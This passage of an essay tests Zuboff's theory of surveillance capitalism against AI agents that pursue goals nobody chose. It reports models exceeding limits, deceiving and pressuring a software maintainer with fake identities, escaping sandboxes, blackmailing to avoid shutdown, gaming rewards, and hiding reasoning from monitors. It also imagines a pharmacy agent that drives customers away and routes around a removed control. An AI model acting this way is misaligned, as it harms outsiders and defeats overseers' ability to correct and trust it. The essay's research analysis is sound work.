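Facebook's Adam Kramer and two academic colleagues published the better-known study, on emotional contagion, in 2014. In an experiment on 689,003 users over a week in January 2012, they hid some of the positive posts from one group's news feeds and some of the negative posts from another's, then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote. This was milder than Zuboff's description, in which one group saw mostly positive messages and another saw mostly negative ones.

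People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote. Participants wrote an average of fewer than 180 words each that week, so the reduction came to one positive word for every five or six people. By convention, statisticians call an effect small if it is a fifth of the ordinary variation between people, and this one was a fiftieth. Zuboff mentions that the effect was small, but she also says that the results "left no doubt" about Facebook's reach into the daily lives of hundreds of thousands of people. The results do leave some doubt, because people can use fewer positive words without being sad.

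The other experiment measured real behavior. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook urged about 61 million users to vote and showed most of them pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that this produced 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 users in the study. That effect is far too small to control any particular person. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so a company that sent such messages only to one party's supporters could decide a close election. Facebook's researchers were right that small effects can add up across a large population. But the result is influence over totals, while Zuboff's language of puppets and guaranteed outcomes suggests control over individuals.

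Several reviewers think Zuboff got this picture from the companies. Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, finds the claims about behavior modification frightening but vague and hard to verify. She came across Zuboff's book on Twitter, searched for it on Google and bought it from Amazon, and she asks whether she chose to review it or the three companies had engineered her decision. Nobody could tell, because nobody knows what she would have done otherwise. She wishes a computer scientist had annotated the passages that rely on vendors' publicity.

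Zygmuntowski, in *Surveil and Control*, a 2022 review, goes further and argues that online ads work much less well than their sellers claim. He says that being accused of having the power to choose presidents is the best marketing an advertising company could get. He accepts that platforms have influence, and cites the voting experiment, but he worries more about what they do by accident, such as spreading hatred because it keeps people clicking. If he is right, much of the harm was never anyone's end, and Zuboff's definition does not cover it for the same reason it does not cover the father's cereal.

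The writer and activist Cory Doctorow made the best-known version of this objection in his 2020 book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*. He thinks Zuboff believes too much of the industry's boasting about persuasion and gives too little weight to its monopolies. A company that shows crib ads to expectant parents is finding people who already want a crib, which is useful but isn't mind control. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there and leaving is difficult, whether or not anyone has conditioned them.

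Doctorow still holds much the same view of the industry. In a Harvard talk reported in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026), he described users stuck with services they have come to hate and explained why technology companies have reason to exaggerate. Investors pay 10 to 20 times annual earnings for shares in a mature company and about twice that for a technology company, often because it promises to take over some other industry. A company that admitted its ads were only fairly good at finding people who want cribs would be worth a lot less.

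I think Doctorow is right about why people stay, and his explanation makes owners more important than Zuboff's does. A company keeps its users locked in partly by suing or blocking anyone who builds a tool to help them leave with their contacts and photos. Dana's abandoned recommender can go on discouraging cooks for three years, but it can't sue the people who build such tools. If the power comes mainly from lock-in, it should begin to weaken soon after the owner is gone.

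Newer evidence on persuasion by AI shows larger effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Each participant in the main groups chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared these participants' agreement with the position, on a 100-point scale, with that of people no model had tried to persuade. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by nearly 16 points on average. In a follow-up a month later, people who had talked to a model still showed more than a third of the original effect.

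Extra training in persuasion made the models as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive. Many of the facts were wrong, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, though Zuboff's theory would lead us to expect it to matter more. The models knew only a little about each person, so the result doesn't prove that years of search logs would be useless. Still, a company could apparently change many minds without any behavioral surplus.

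The participants had agreed to take part and were paying attention, which people scrolling through a news feed often aren't. Telling a researcher that you agree with something is also easier than acting on it. The experiments had human authors too. Although nobody chose the models' sentences or sat in on the conversations, the researchers had decided which side each model would take and told it to win.

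## What it means for an AI agent to pursue a goal no firm chose

A company can choose which side an AI agent takes, as the researchers did with the models in the persuasion experiments. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call an AI agent a "platform agent" if a platform company controls it and designs it to serve the company's interests. Platform companies, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, stand between people and the things they want to buy, read or watch.

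Suppose you ask a shopping agent for a particular pair of running shoes. One store sells them for $80 and pays the agent's owner $2 per sale. Another charges $90 and pays $9. An agent that works for you buys from the first store, while one that works for its owner buys from the second, so you pay $10 more and the owner earns $7 more. You may never find out, since you used an agent to avoid comparing stores yourself.

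Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to influence people much more than today's advertising software does. A recommender relies on statistical patterns across billions of people and usually has little effect on any one of them. An agent that had handled someone's email, groceries and investments for years would know that person "like a close friend," and the agent's owner could exploit that knowledge. Tailoring added very little in the persuasion experiments, which is some reason to doubt this prediction, but an agent that places orders itself doesn't need to persuade anyone.

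Kapoor and colleagues think companies will build such agents by default. The big platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover, and they fear that a rival's agent will take their customers. These pressures resemble Zuboff's economic imperatives. Like Zuboff, Kapoor and colleagues deny that the outcome is inevitable. They propose "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own machine or in a private cloud and have no obligations to the platform.

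Zuboff's theory applies to platform agents unchanged. The company builds the agent, decides that it should favor sellers who pay, can retrain it and keeps the $9. No employee picks the expensive shoes, just as no employee at Google picks the ad you see.

Moving the agent to your own laptop would change whose goals it is supposed to serve. It could still end up with a goal that neither you nor any company chose, because of how engineers train these systems.

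### Where an unchosen goal can come from

Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers and actions that score well, which makes similar behavior more likely. For agents, the score often depends on whether the agent finished its task. As with the heating program, nobody writes a goal into the model directly.

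An AI agent could come to pursue a goal no firm chose in several ways. The training score may measure something slightly different from what the company wants. The model may learn a rule that fits the training examples but goes wrong elsewhere, or pick up preferences that nobody was looking for. An agent may also adopt a new goal during a job, as a step toward finishing it.

### Rewarding a stand-in

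Companies can't easily measure whether an answer is good for the person who gets it, so they measure something close to that, which researchers call a proxy. Dana's recommender had this problem with canceled orders.

OpenAI ran into the problem on April 25, 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, including one in which the model admired a plan to sell excrement on a stick. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

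Suppose a hundred people show the model their business plans, and eighty of the plans are bad. An honest model gets a thumbs-up from the twenty people with good plans, and perhaps from another twenty who are glad of the warning. A flattering model might get a thumbs-up from ninety. Training that increases the number of thumbs-up will make the model more flattering, even if nobody at the company asked for flattery.

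OpenAI chose the buttons as a measure, and a company that rewards whatever pleases its customers shouldn't be surprised when its model starts flattering them. A few expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the users who tried the update in advance liked it, and OpenAI released it. Zuboff would recognize a company trusting the numbers that were good for business. But OpenAI abandoned the update three days after releasing it, so it probably didn't intend the flattery. Commercial motives may explain why OpenAI chose that measure, but to explain the flattery we also need to know how training on the measure changed the model.

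GPT-4o was answering questions in a chat, not working through long jobs as an agent does. But engineers also use rewards to train agents, and an agent trained on a bad proxy can do more damage.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A program trained on a sensible score can still learn the wrong objective, as the heating program did. Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a real case in 2022 using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps toward a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, their program ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skillfully.

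Language models can also learn behavior that their training examples don't show. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with a program and gets code with a security flaw but no warning about it. They then asked the model about subjects other than code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were what they called misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

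In a control experiment that helps explain this, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples didn't become hostile, so the code alone wasn't responsible, and the deception in the original examples probably was. Training may have produced a general readiness to harm people because that was an easy way to fit 6,000 examples of harming them.

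According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers produced the same effect in three families of models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A model with this problem may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a company that tests only for refusals could miss it.

The effect also varies across questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the extra training could help predict how well it would answer particular questions afterward. The extra training may therefore build partly on tendencies the model already had.

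Betley's experiment is mixed evidence of an unchosen goal. Nobody chose the model's talk of enslaving humans, which followed training on flawed code that the researchers did choose. But most of its answers were still harmless, and a model that sometimes makes hostile remarks isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. The CoinRun program is clearer evidence, because it was at least heading for a particular place.

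### Preferences nobody specified

A model may also favor some outcomes over others without anyone having meant it to. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such preferences by repeatedly showing models two outcomes from a list of 500 and asking which they preferred. They also checked whether the answers were consistent. If a model prefers a new hospital to a park, and the park to a statue, it should also prefer the hospital to the statue. When the answers are consistent enough, researchers can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model usually picks the outcome with the higher number.

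More capable models gave more consistent answers. The utilities also let the researchers calculate how much of one thing a model would trade for another, and some results were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten lives in the United States. It is hard to believe anyone at OpenAI wanted this. The preference presumably came from the model's training text or the people who rated its answers.

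But the ratio may exaggerate the preference. Suppose that multiplying the number of lives by ten changes the model's answers only slightly, and that replacing "the United States" with "Japan" changes them by the same amount. The calculation then gives a ratio of ten to one, although the model barely favors either country. It would be odder that the number of lives affects its answers so little. The models also had to pick one of the two outcomes, and people also often lean slightly toward one option when they have to choose between two things they don't care about.

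A model's actions are better evidence of its preferences than its statements. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage AI safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the research. The refusals could reflect a preference that nobody specified. They could also be an unintended effect of developers training the models to refuse other requests.

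### A subgoal on the way to a task

An agent has to break a long job into smaller ones. If you ask it to book a flight, it will need to find the airline's website, and you won't mind that you never told it to. But it can also take steps you would never have agreed to. If a man asks his nephew to sell his car and the nephew turns back the odometer to get a better price, the man chose the sale but not the tampering.

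AISI discovered a serious case of this in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing seven models on an exercise in which an agent must find protected data in a simulated network. To see what the models could do, AISI had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

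Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with unauthorized actions among the 43 that used Mythos 5. The behavior recurred, but in a minority of runs.

Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete the exercise. Mistakes in the setup contributed, since the instructions in some runs ruled out the intended solution. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent tried permitted methods first in the worst run. It continued its attack until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

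One possible excuse is that the model thought it was all a game. During the run, it had called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They went back to the point just before the model submitted the harmful code and edited its summary of its work so far, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation where it could do no damage. Separately, they asked it what it thought about the maintainer and the rules.

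With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would hurt a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a trap, although many programmers use them. In 12 percent of its answers, it argued that the dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial, although the year was in fact 2026.

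The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. They suspect training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish, whether true or not. They admit their evidence is indirect, since they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

If they are right, commercial pressure may have contributed. Customers want agents that finish what they start, which gives a company a reason to reward persistence. Zuboff's theory would help explain that pressure, but it wouldn't make the deception part of anyone's business plan. Anthropic gained nothing from the fake identities, and AISI is a public body that was running a test.

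The problem extends beyond one model or company. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's record is less reassuring than it looks, though, because its stated reasons for not trying were mainly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's were mostly that such an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

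*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from settings other than security exercises. It presents cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers, and also discusses an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

Nobody chose what Mythos 5 did to the maintainer, but Anthropic had some warning about this kind of behavior. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk report that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task. In the system card for Mythos 5, the safety document accompanying the model, Anthropic acknowledged "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals" and added that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive.

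Mythos 5 also never abandoned the exercise for another project. In a September 2026 assessment of separate incidents in security tests, Anthropic likewise found that its models had kept trying to solve their assigned exercises. People set the final goal, as the uncle did when he asked his nephew to sell the car.

### When a company sees the problem first

AISI's October summary of the investigation (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within its limits. A company that finds an alignment problem before release can decide not to sell the model. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests.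 According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

OpenAI had made a different decision with GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests before the model's release, in which it attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI ran these tests with the protective filters switched off, and OpenAI released the model. A company can therefore know about a tendency it didn't choose, decide that its safeguards are good enough, and choose to sell the model.

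OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product in a competitive market. Zuboff might answer that an agent that won't stick to its task is a bad product anyway. Both could be true. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's newer models appear to behave much better than Mythos 5. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported on Anthropic's tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to separate an agent from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

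These figures are hard to interpret because models often detect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own audits found signs that this awareness affected Mythos 5.2's behavior in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changes.

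AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the models released soon after Mythos 5 showed a similar improvement. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's simulated exercises. Its bad results may therefore reflect its ordinary behavior more reliably than the later models' good results reflect theirs.

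If better training is responsible, companies can remove at least some unchosen goals. But better training would also make platform agents more effective. The shopping agent that buys the $90 shoes, for example, is perfectly aligned with the platform that owns it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the techniques companies use to align AI can also enforce a platform's rules on its users.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

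Some researchers think people read too much into this kind of behavior. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from AISI itself, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace ran a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, and at first he thought Nim was making sentences. After studying videotapes of Nim, he concluded that the chimpanzee was largely imitating and responding to his teachers.

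Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk making the same mistake. Many claims about scheming rest on striking anecdotes or on experiments without proper controls. Researchers also use words like "pretend" and "prefer" before they have ruled out simpler explanations.

This criticism is strong against some of these cases. GPT-4o flattered people, but there is no sign that it planned to, or that it tried something else when a compliment failed. The hostile answers in Betley's experiment and the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* are patterns in what models say. It would be safer to describe all three as tendencies rather than goals, though tendencies can still do harm.

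Mythos 5 is a better candidate for having a goal because when one method failed, it looked for another way to reach the same result. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the kind of controlled experiment that Summerfield asks for, varying the evidence that the maintainer was real and checking whether the model's behavior changed. If the model had only been acting out a story about a hacker, strong evidence that the victim was real should have made it stop. It continued, so the need to solve the exercise predicted its behavior better than its statements about harm did.

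The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it took place in a simulation and a model could have noticed that. In 89 percent of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10 percent. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack also stopped it in 22 of 25 trials, which is what we would expect if it were playing a role and the instruction had changed that role.

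But "goal" can mean a learned objective, like the heating program's warm hall, without implying that a model wants or understands anything. In that sense, Mythos 5 probably did have the goal of getting its code accepted.

This goal is a poor counterexample to Zuboff's claim because it was a step toward one that people had assigned. In cases such as the hostile answers, nobody had chosen anything like the result, but the behavior was hardly goal-directed. The CoinRun program comes closer, since it ran steadily toward a place its makers hadn't meant as the goal, but it was only playing a simple game. Lynch and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility from 2025 experiments, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, though staying switched on could have been a means of finishing a task. None of these cases shows an AI agent doing complicated work in the real world for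 a final goal that nobody gave it.

### Who did what

In most of these cases, as with the guard dog, some of the five senses of authorship apply and others don't. In the table, releasing a model despite a warning counts as partly endorsing what it does. The last column lists only who has explained the behavior so far, because it is still unsettled who must answer for it.

| Case | Who made it? | Who chose the end? | Who could steer it? | Who endorsed the result? | Who has explained it? |
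|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent that favors paying sellers | The platform company | The company | The company | The company | The company, if anyone asks |
| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI | Nobody, but OpenAI chose the reward | OpenAI | OpenAI in part, until it withdrew the update | OpenAI |
| Hostile answers after training on flawed code | OpenAI, then Betley's team | Nobody, but the team chose the examples | Betley's team | Nobody | Betley's team |
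| GPT-4o's valuation of lives | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI, by retraining it | Nobody, as far as we know | Mazeika's team, in part |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Anthropic | AISI chose the exercise, but nobody chose the deception | AISI during the test, Anthropic through training | Nobody, but Anthropic knew of similar behavior | AISI and Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's failures in alignment tests | OpenAI | Nobody, as far as we know | OpenAI | Nobody, since OpenAI shelved the model | OpenAI, briefly |

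## Does the theory have anything to say about such agents?

Zuboff's theory is easy to apply to the shopping agent, because the platform company chose the end that agent serves. It is much harder to apply to another kind of agent. Suppose a drugstore chain leases an agent from an AI company to call customers about their prescriptions. In training, the AI company rewarded the agent for having few cases open at the end of the day. Most customers take one or two drugs, and the agent can settle their questions in a minute. One customer, Ruth, takes seven, two of which interact badly, so her case stays open for days. The agent discovers that a case also closes when the customer moves to another drugstore, and it begins telling people like Ruth, politely and persuasively, that they would be happier elsewhere. The chain removes the transfer form from the agent's menu, so the agent reads out a competitor's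 phone number instead. Ruth goes a week without her blood pressure pills while the new store sorts out her records.

Nobody wanted this to happen. The chain is losing the customers who buy the most, and the AI company will probably lose the chain as a customer. Yet the agent records what Ruth does, predicts what will make her leave and steers her toward leaving, much as Zuboff says surveillance capitalists do. The case is imaginary, but real models have done similar things. GPT-4o learned to flatter people from a badly chosen reward, and Mythos 5 looked for another way when the permitted ones failed.

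A critic could use such cases to build an argument against Zuboff:

1. Her theory explains and criticizes power by the ends of its authors.
2. Some AI agents act on people toward ends that no author chose.
3. Her theory has no other way to explain or criticize power.
4. Therefore, her theory has nothing to say about what these agents do to people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Experiments so far only partly support the claim that such agents exist, but a theory of power shouldn't depend on their never existing.

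Zuboff can also criticize power without showing that anyone intended harm. In her 2022 article, she writes that surveillance capitalism "fails any reasonable test of responsible global stewardship." Stewards can fail without meaning any harm, like a babysitter who falls asleep while a toddler climbs onto the stove. Zuboff's "right to the future tense" also applies to Ruth, who meant to pick up her pills and didn't. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a similar standard for robots. It describes a "consent gap", in which no identifiable consent authorizes what a robot physically does. An investigator would look for such a gap by asking what people had agreed to, not what anyone had intended.

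These standards can show that something went wrong for Ruth, but not why. Zuboff usually explains what a system does by finding out who profits from it, and here nobody does, except perhaps the competitor. Her defenders could try to supply an explanation in several ways, but each has a drawback.

### Blaming the people who build the agent

The simplest reply is that people built the agent, chose its reward and leased it to a drugstore, so they author what it does.

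Zuboff's comments suggest that she sees AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism. The headline of her December 2025 interview with El País describes AI as surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand." In a post for Harvard's Carr Center, she writes that new chatbots intensify the ethos of surveillance capitalism. She quotes a report by the campaign group Privacy International that traces generative AI to the exploitation of personal data. She also cites Google's plan to use opted-in users' Gmail and Drive data for "personalized" ads, and OpenAI's plan to test ads in its chatbot to help cover its vast expenses.

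OpenAI's position resembles Google's in 2000, when a popular service needed money and its owners turned to advertising. But in all of these examples, companies are using AI to collect data or sell ads, and no AI system is doing something its company didn't want.

Zuboff's planned book on AI had not appeared by early December 2026. Her British publisher lists an untitled book due on March 18, 2027 (Zuboff, 2027), but the listing describes a fight between surveillance capitalism and democracy and doesn't mention AI. A Russian volume came out in 2025, but Pobedonostsev describes it in *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism* as a book about the political future of digital societies.

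Zuboff's term for the big companies' older information systems, "blind-by-design", may be more helpful. *Notes from the New Frontier of Power* uses it because these systems can't distinguish sound information from corrupt information and so spread both. The designers chose a system that couldn't detect falsehoods, even though they didn't choose each falsehood it spread. Similarly, the AI company didn't choose to send Ruth away, but it chose a reward that was the same whether the agent helped her or got rid of her. This criticism is more useful than just saying that somebody built the agent, because it identifies a decision the company could have made differently.

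This reply explains why the agent exists but not what it does. The chain leased an agent because agents are cheaper than clerks, and the AI company rewarded closed cases because they are easy to count. With the same reward and slightly different training, the agent might have done its job properly, or it might have marked cases as closed without calling anyone. Nobody could tell which from the company's business plan.

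This also limits what a change of owner could achieve. A public hospital with no profit motive would lose Ruth in the same way if it leased the same agent. To prevent that, somebody would have to change the agent's reward, or at least monitor how the agent pursued it.

### When "the AI did it" is an excuse

Zuboff would probably suspect the drugstore chain of using its agent to conceal its own role. In her article on collective action, she writes that capitalism has long benefited from hiding inside "the Trojan horse of technology", because this confuses the public. Her best example is Schmidt's remark about what search engines retain, and an executive who says "the AI transferred those customers" sounds much like Schmidt.

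Schmidt's sentence, however, had the wrong subject, because Google decided how long to keep its search histories. No person at either company thought of sending customers to a competitor, so the drugstore executive's sentence has the right subject. The executive's statement is true, but it can still be a bad excuse, just as a dog's owner can truthfully say "My dog bit him" and still have to explain why the gate was open.

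So we need to find out whether the people who blame the AI could reasonably have prevented the harm. That depends on what they foresaw, what prevention would have required, and what they did once somebody told them about it.

The companies didn't have to foresee the exact harm. Nobody could have guessed that the agent would read out a competitor's phone number, but the AI company might well have known that its agents sometimes close cases in ways that don't help the customer. If so, it had enough warning to look for the problem.

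AI companies do have such warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills also reports that as models become more capable, they get better at gaming the rewards they receive in training. The drugstore agent gamed its rewards in this way, so the result should not have completely surprised its developer.

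The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees share their view. A drugstore also can't work out what to check from a general fear that models will trick their makers. But courts often treat what employees learn at work as something their company knows, so an executive can't escape blame just by not reading the memos. Nor should a company benefit from refusing to test its product, so it is fairer to ask what it would have found by testing.

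For the cost of prevention, American law has a simple formula. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor, proposed comparing three quantities. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the agent persuades 40 customers a day to leave, and a clerk could check each case in two minutes. The clerk would need 80 minutes, which costs $32 at $24 an hour. Suppose also that one unchecked transfer in a thousand puts somebody in the hospital, at a cost of $20,000. The expected loss is 40 × 0.001 × $20,000, or $800 a day. Because $32 is less than $800, the chain was careless under Hand's test not to pay the clerk.

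The result could easily be different if the only way to prevent the harm were to do without agents entirely, because the chain would then have to count the loss of everything useful they did, such as reminding thousands of other customers to take their pills. Hand's formula also doesn't account for who pays for the precaution and who suffers the harm. The chain pays the clerk but Ruth ends up in the hospital, so the chain may be tempted to skip the check even when it is clearly worth making.

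A company's response to a complaint is often the easiest of these matters to judge. If Ruth's daughter calls on Monday and the chain stops the agent that afternoon, the chain has a fairly good case that it never wanted the result. If it knowingly lets the agent continue while it waits for the quarterly figures, it has by then endorsed what the agent does. Removing the transfer form was a reasonable first step, but it was no longer enough once the chain knew that the agent had found a way around it.

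The real incidents give mixed results. OpenAI acted quickly once users complained about the flattery, but it had released the update despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic had foreseen the kind of harm Mythos 5 did, though not the fake identities. AISI could have prevented the attack by cutting the agents off from the internet, but the test would have been less realistic. Anthropic and AISI both investigated afterward and published what they found. Mythos 5 came up with the deception on its own, but both organizations still have to explain why it was able to reach a stranger.

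Applying these tests requires evidence, and the company holds most of it. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system of certified records from which investigators could work out what caused a harm. It points out that safety rules already depend on somebody being able to reconstruct an incident. Zuboff asks "Who knows?" about people's data, but the question is useful here too. If a chain stores every recording of Ruth's voice but keeps no log of what its agent did, it has chosen to keep proof of what she said while leaving her little way to prove what the agent did.

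Even a full log may mislead investigators. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Investigators would therefore do better to rely on records of what an agent did than on its stated reasons.

The drawback of these tests for Zuboff is that companies will sometimes pass them. A company is telling the truth about its agent if nobody could have foreseen the harm, prevention would have been ruinously expensive, and the company acted at once. Her suspicion is a good reason to investigate, but we can't infer the result from it.

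### Blaming the competition

Zuboff's puppet metaphor suggests that no person was the real author of surveillance capitalism. If competitive pressure determined what Google did, perhaps it also determined what the drugstore's agent did.

Competition explains why developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and it can also explain which goals survive among those that nobody chose. Suppose ten drugstore chains lease ten agents, each with a different quirk that nobody chose. One agent sends difficult customers away, and its chain cancels the lease. Another talks people into refilling prescriptions they no longer need. Its chain makes more money that year and renews the lease, and other chains switch to the same agent. Before long, most drugstore agents in the country are pushing unnecessary refills without anyone having told them to.

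Zuboff's theory therefore predicts that unchosen goals will last longer if they are profitable. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies fix agents that undercharge customers faster than those that overcharge them. If both kinds of error last equally long, the imperatives matter less than she thinks.

If a manager sees the refill figures and decides to leave the agent alone, the company has also endorsed the result. From then on, the case looks much like Google's advertising business, where people make money from behavior they could stop. The company can therefore adopt a goal that nobody chose at first, without any change in the agent.

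Employees Mills spoke to at the AI companies worry about the same pressure and fear that executives will choose profits over safety. The companies deny that they have to make that choice. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic cited delays to the early training of a recent model that had allowed more time for security. These statements are partly public relations, but OpenAI did shelve a model in September, so the pressure evidently leaves companies some choice.

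Competition can't explain how an agent got its quirk, any more than natural selection explains why a particular moth was born dark. The more serious problem is that explaining the quirk by competition weakens Zuboff's argument about blame. If economic imperatives are responsible for what the agent does, an executive can blame the market, which is an even better excuse than "the AI did it" because Zuboff's own theory would support it.

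### Counting the agent among the "others"

Zuboff defines instrumentarian power as serving "others' ends", a phrase that doesn't require the others to be human. A defender could therefore count the drugstore's agent among the others and say its end is to empty its list of cases. On that reading, Ruth faces instrumentarian power in the ordinary sense, because something is watching and steering her for a purpose that isn't hers.

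Much of Zuboff's account of how companies operate would also apply to the agent. Any agent whose goal depends on what people do has a reason to learn about them. If the agent knows that Ruth hates waiting on hold, it can more easily persuade her to leave, especially if it can also find out when she is tired. Zuboff found the sequence of watching, predicting and intervening in companies that sell ads, but an agent with no interest in money could use it for nearly any goal that involves other people. The agent also doesn't need Ruth as a customer or a worker, so the reciprocity that once restrained employers wouldn't restrain it.

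Zuboff would then have to give up her claim that technologies are always means and never ends in themselves. She would also have to drop the puppet metaphor, or apply it only to some machines.

She would also have to say what kind of end an agent needs in order to exercise power. If a learned objective is sufficient, the heating program that kept the hall at 70 degrees was exercising power over the family in the hot bedrooms, which seems implausible. If the agent must understand that Ruth has purposes of her own and decide to override them, perhaps no existing agent qualifies. Mythos 5 is hard to classify even by this standard, because its statements about the harm had so little effect on what it did.

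It is reasonable to draw the line between an agent that works on people and one that merely affects them. The heating program affects the family but responds only to vents and temperatures. The drugstore's agent tracks what Ruth wants and changes its approach when she resists. That is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, and a regulator could check for it without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

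Even so, the reply gives Zuboff little help with remedies. She wants laws that ban certain company practices, and such laws work because executives want to avoid fines and prison. An agent whose goal is an empty list has no reason to avoid either one, unless a fine opens a new case. Usually only the company that runs the agent can retrain it or switch it off, so a law meant to stop the agent would still have to apply to the company.

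### The responsibility gap

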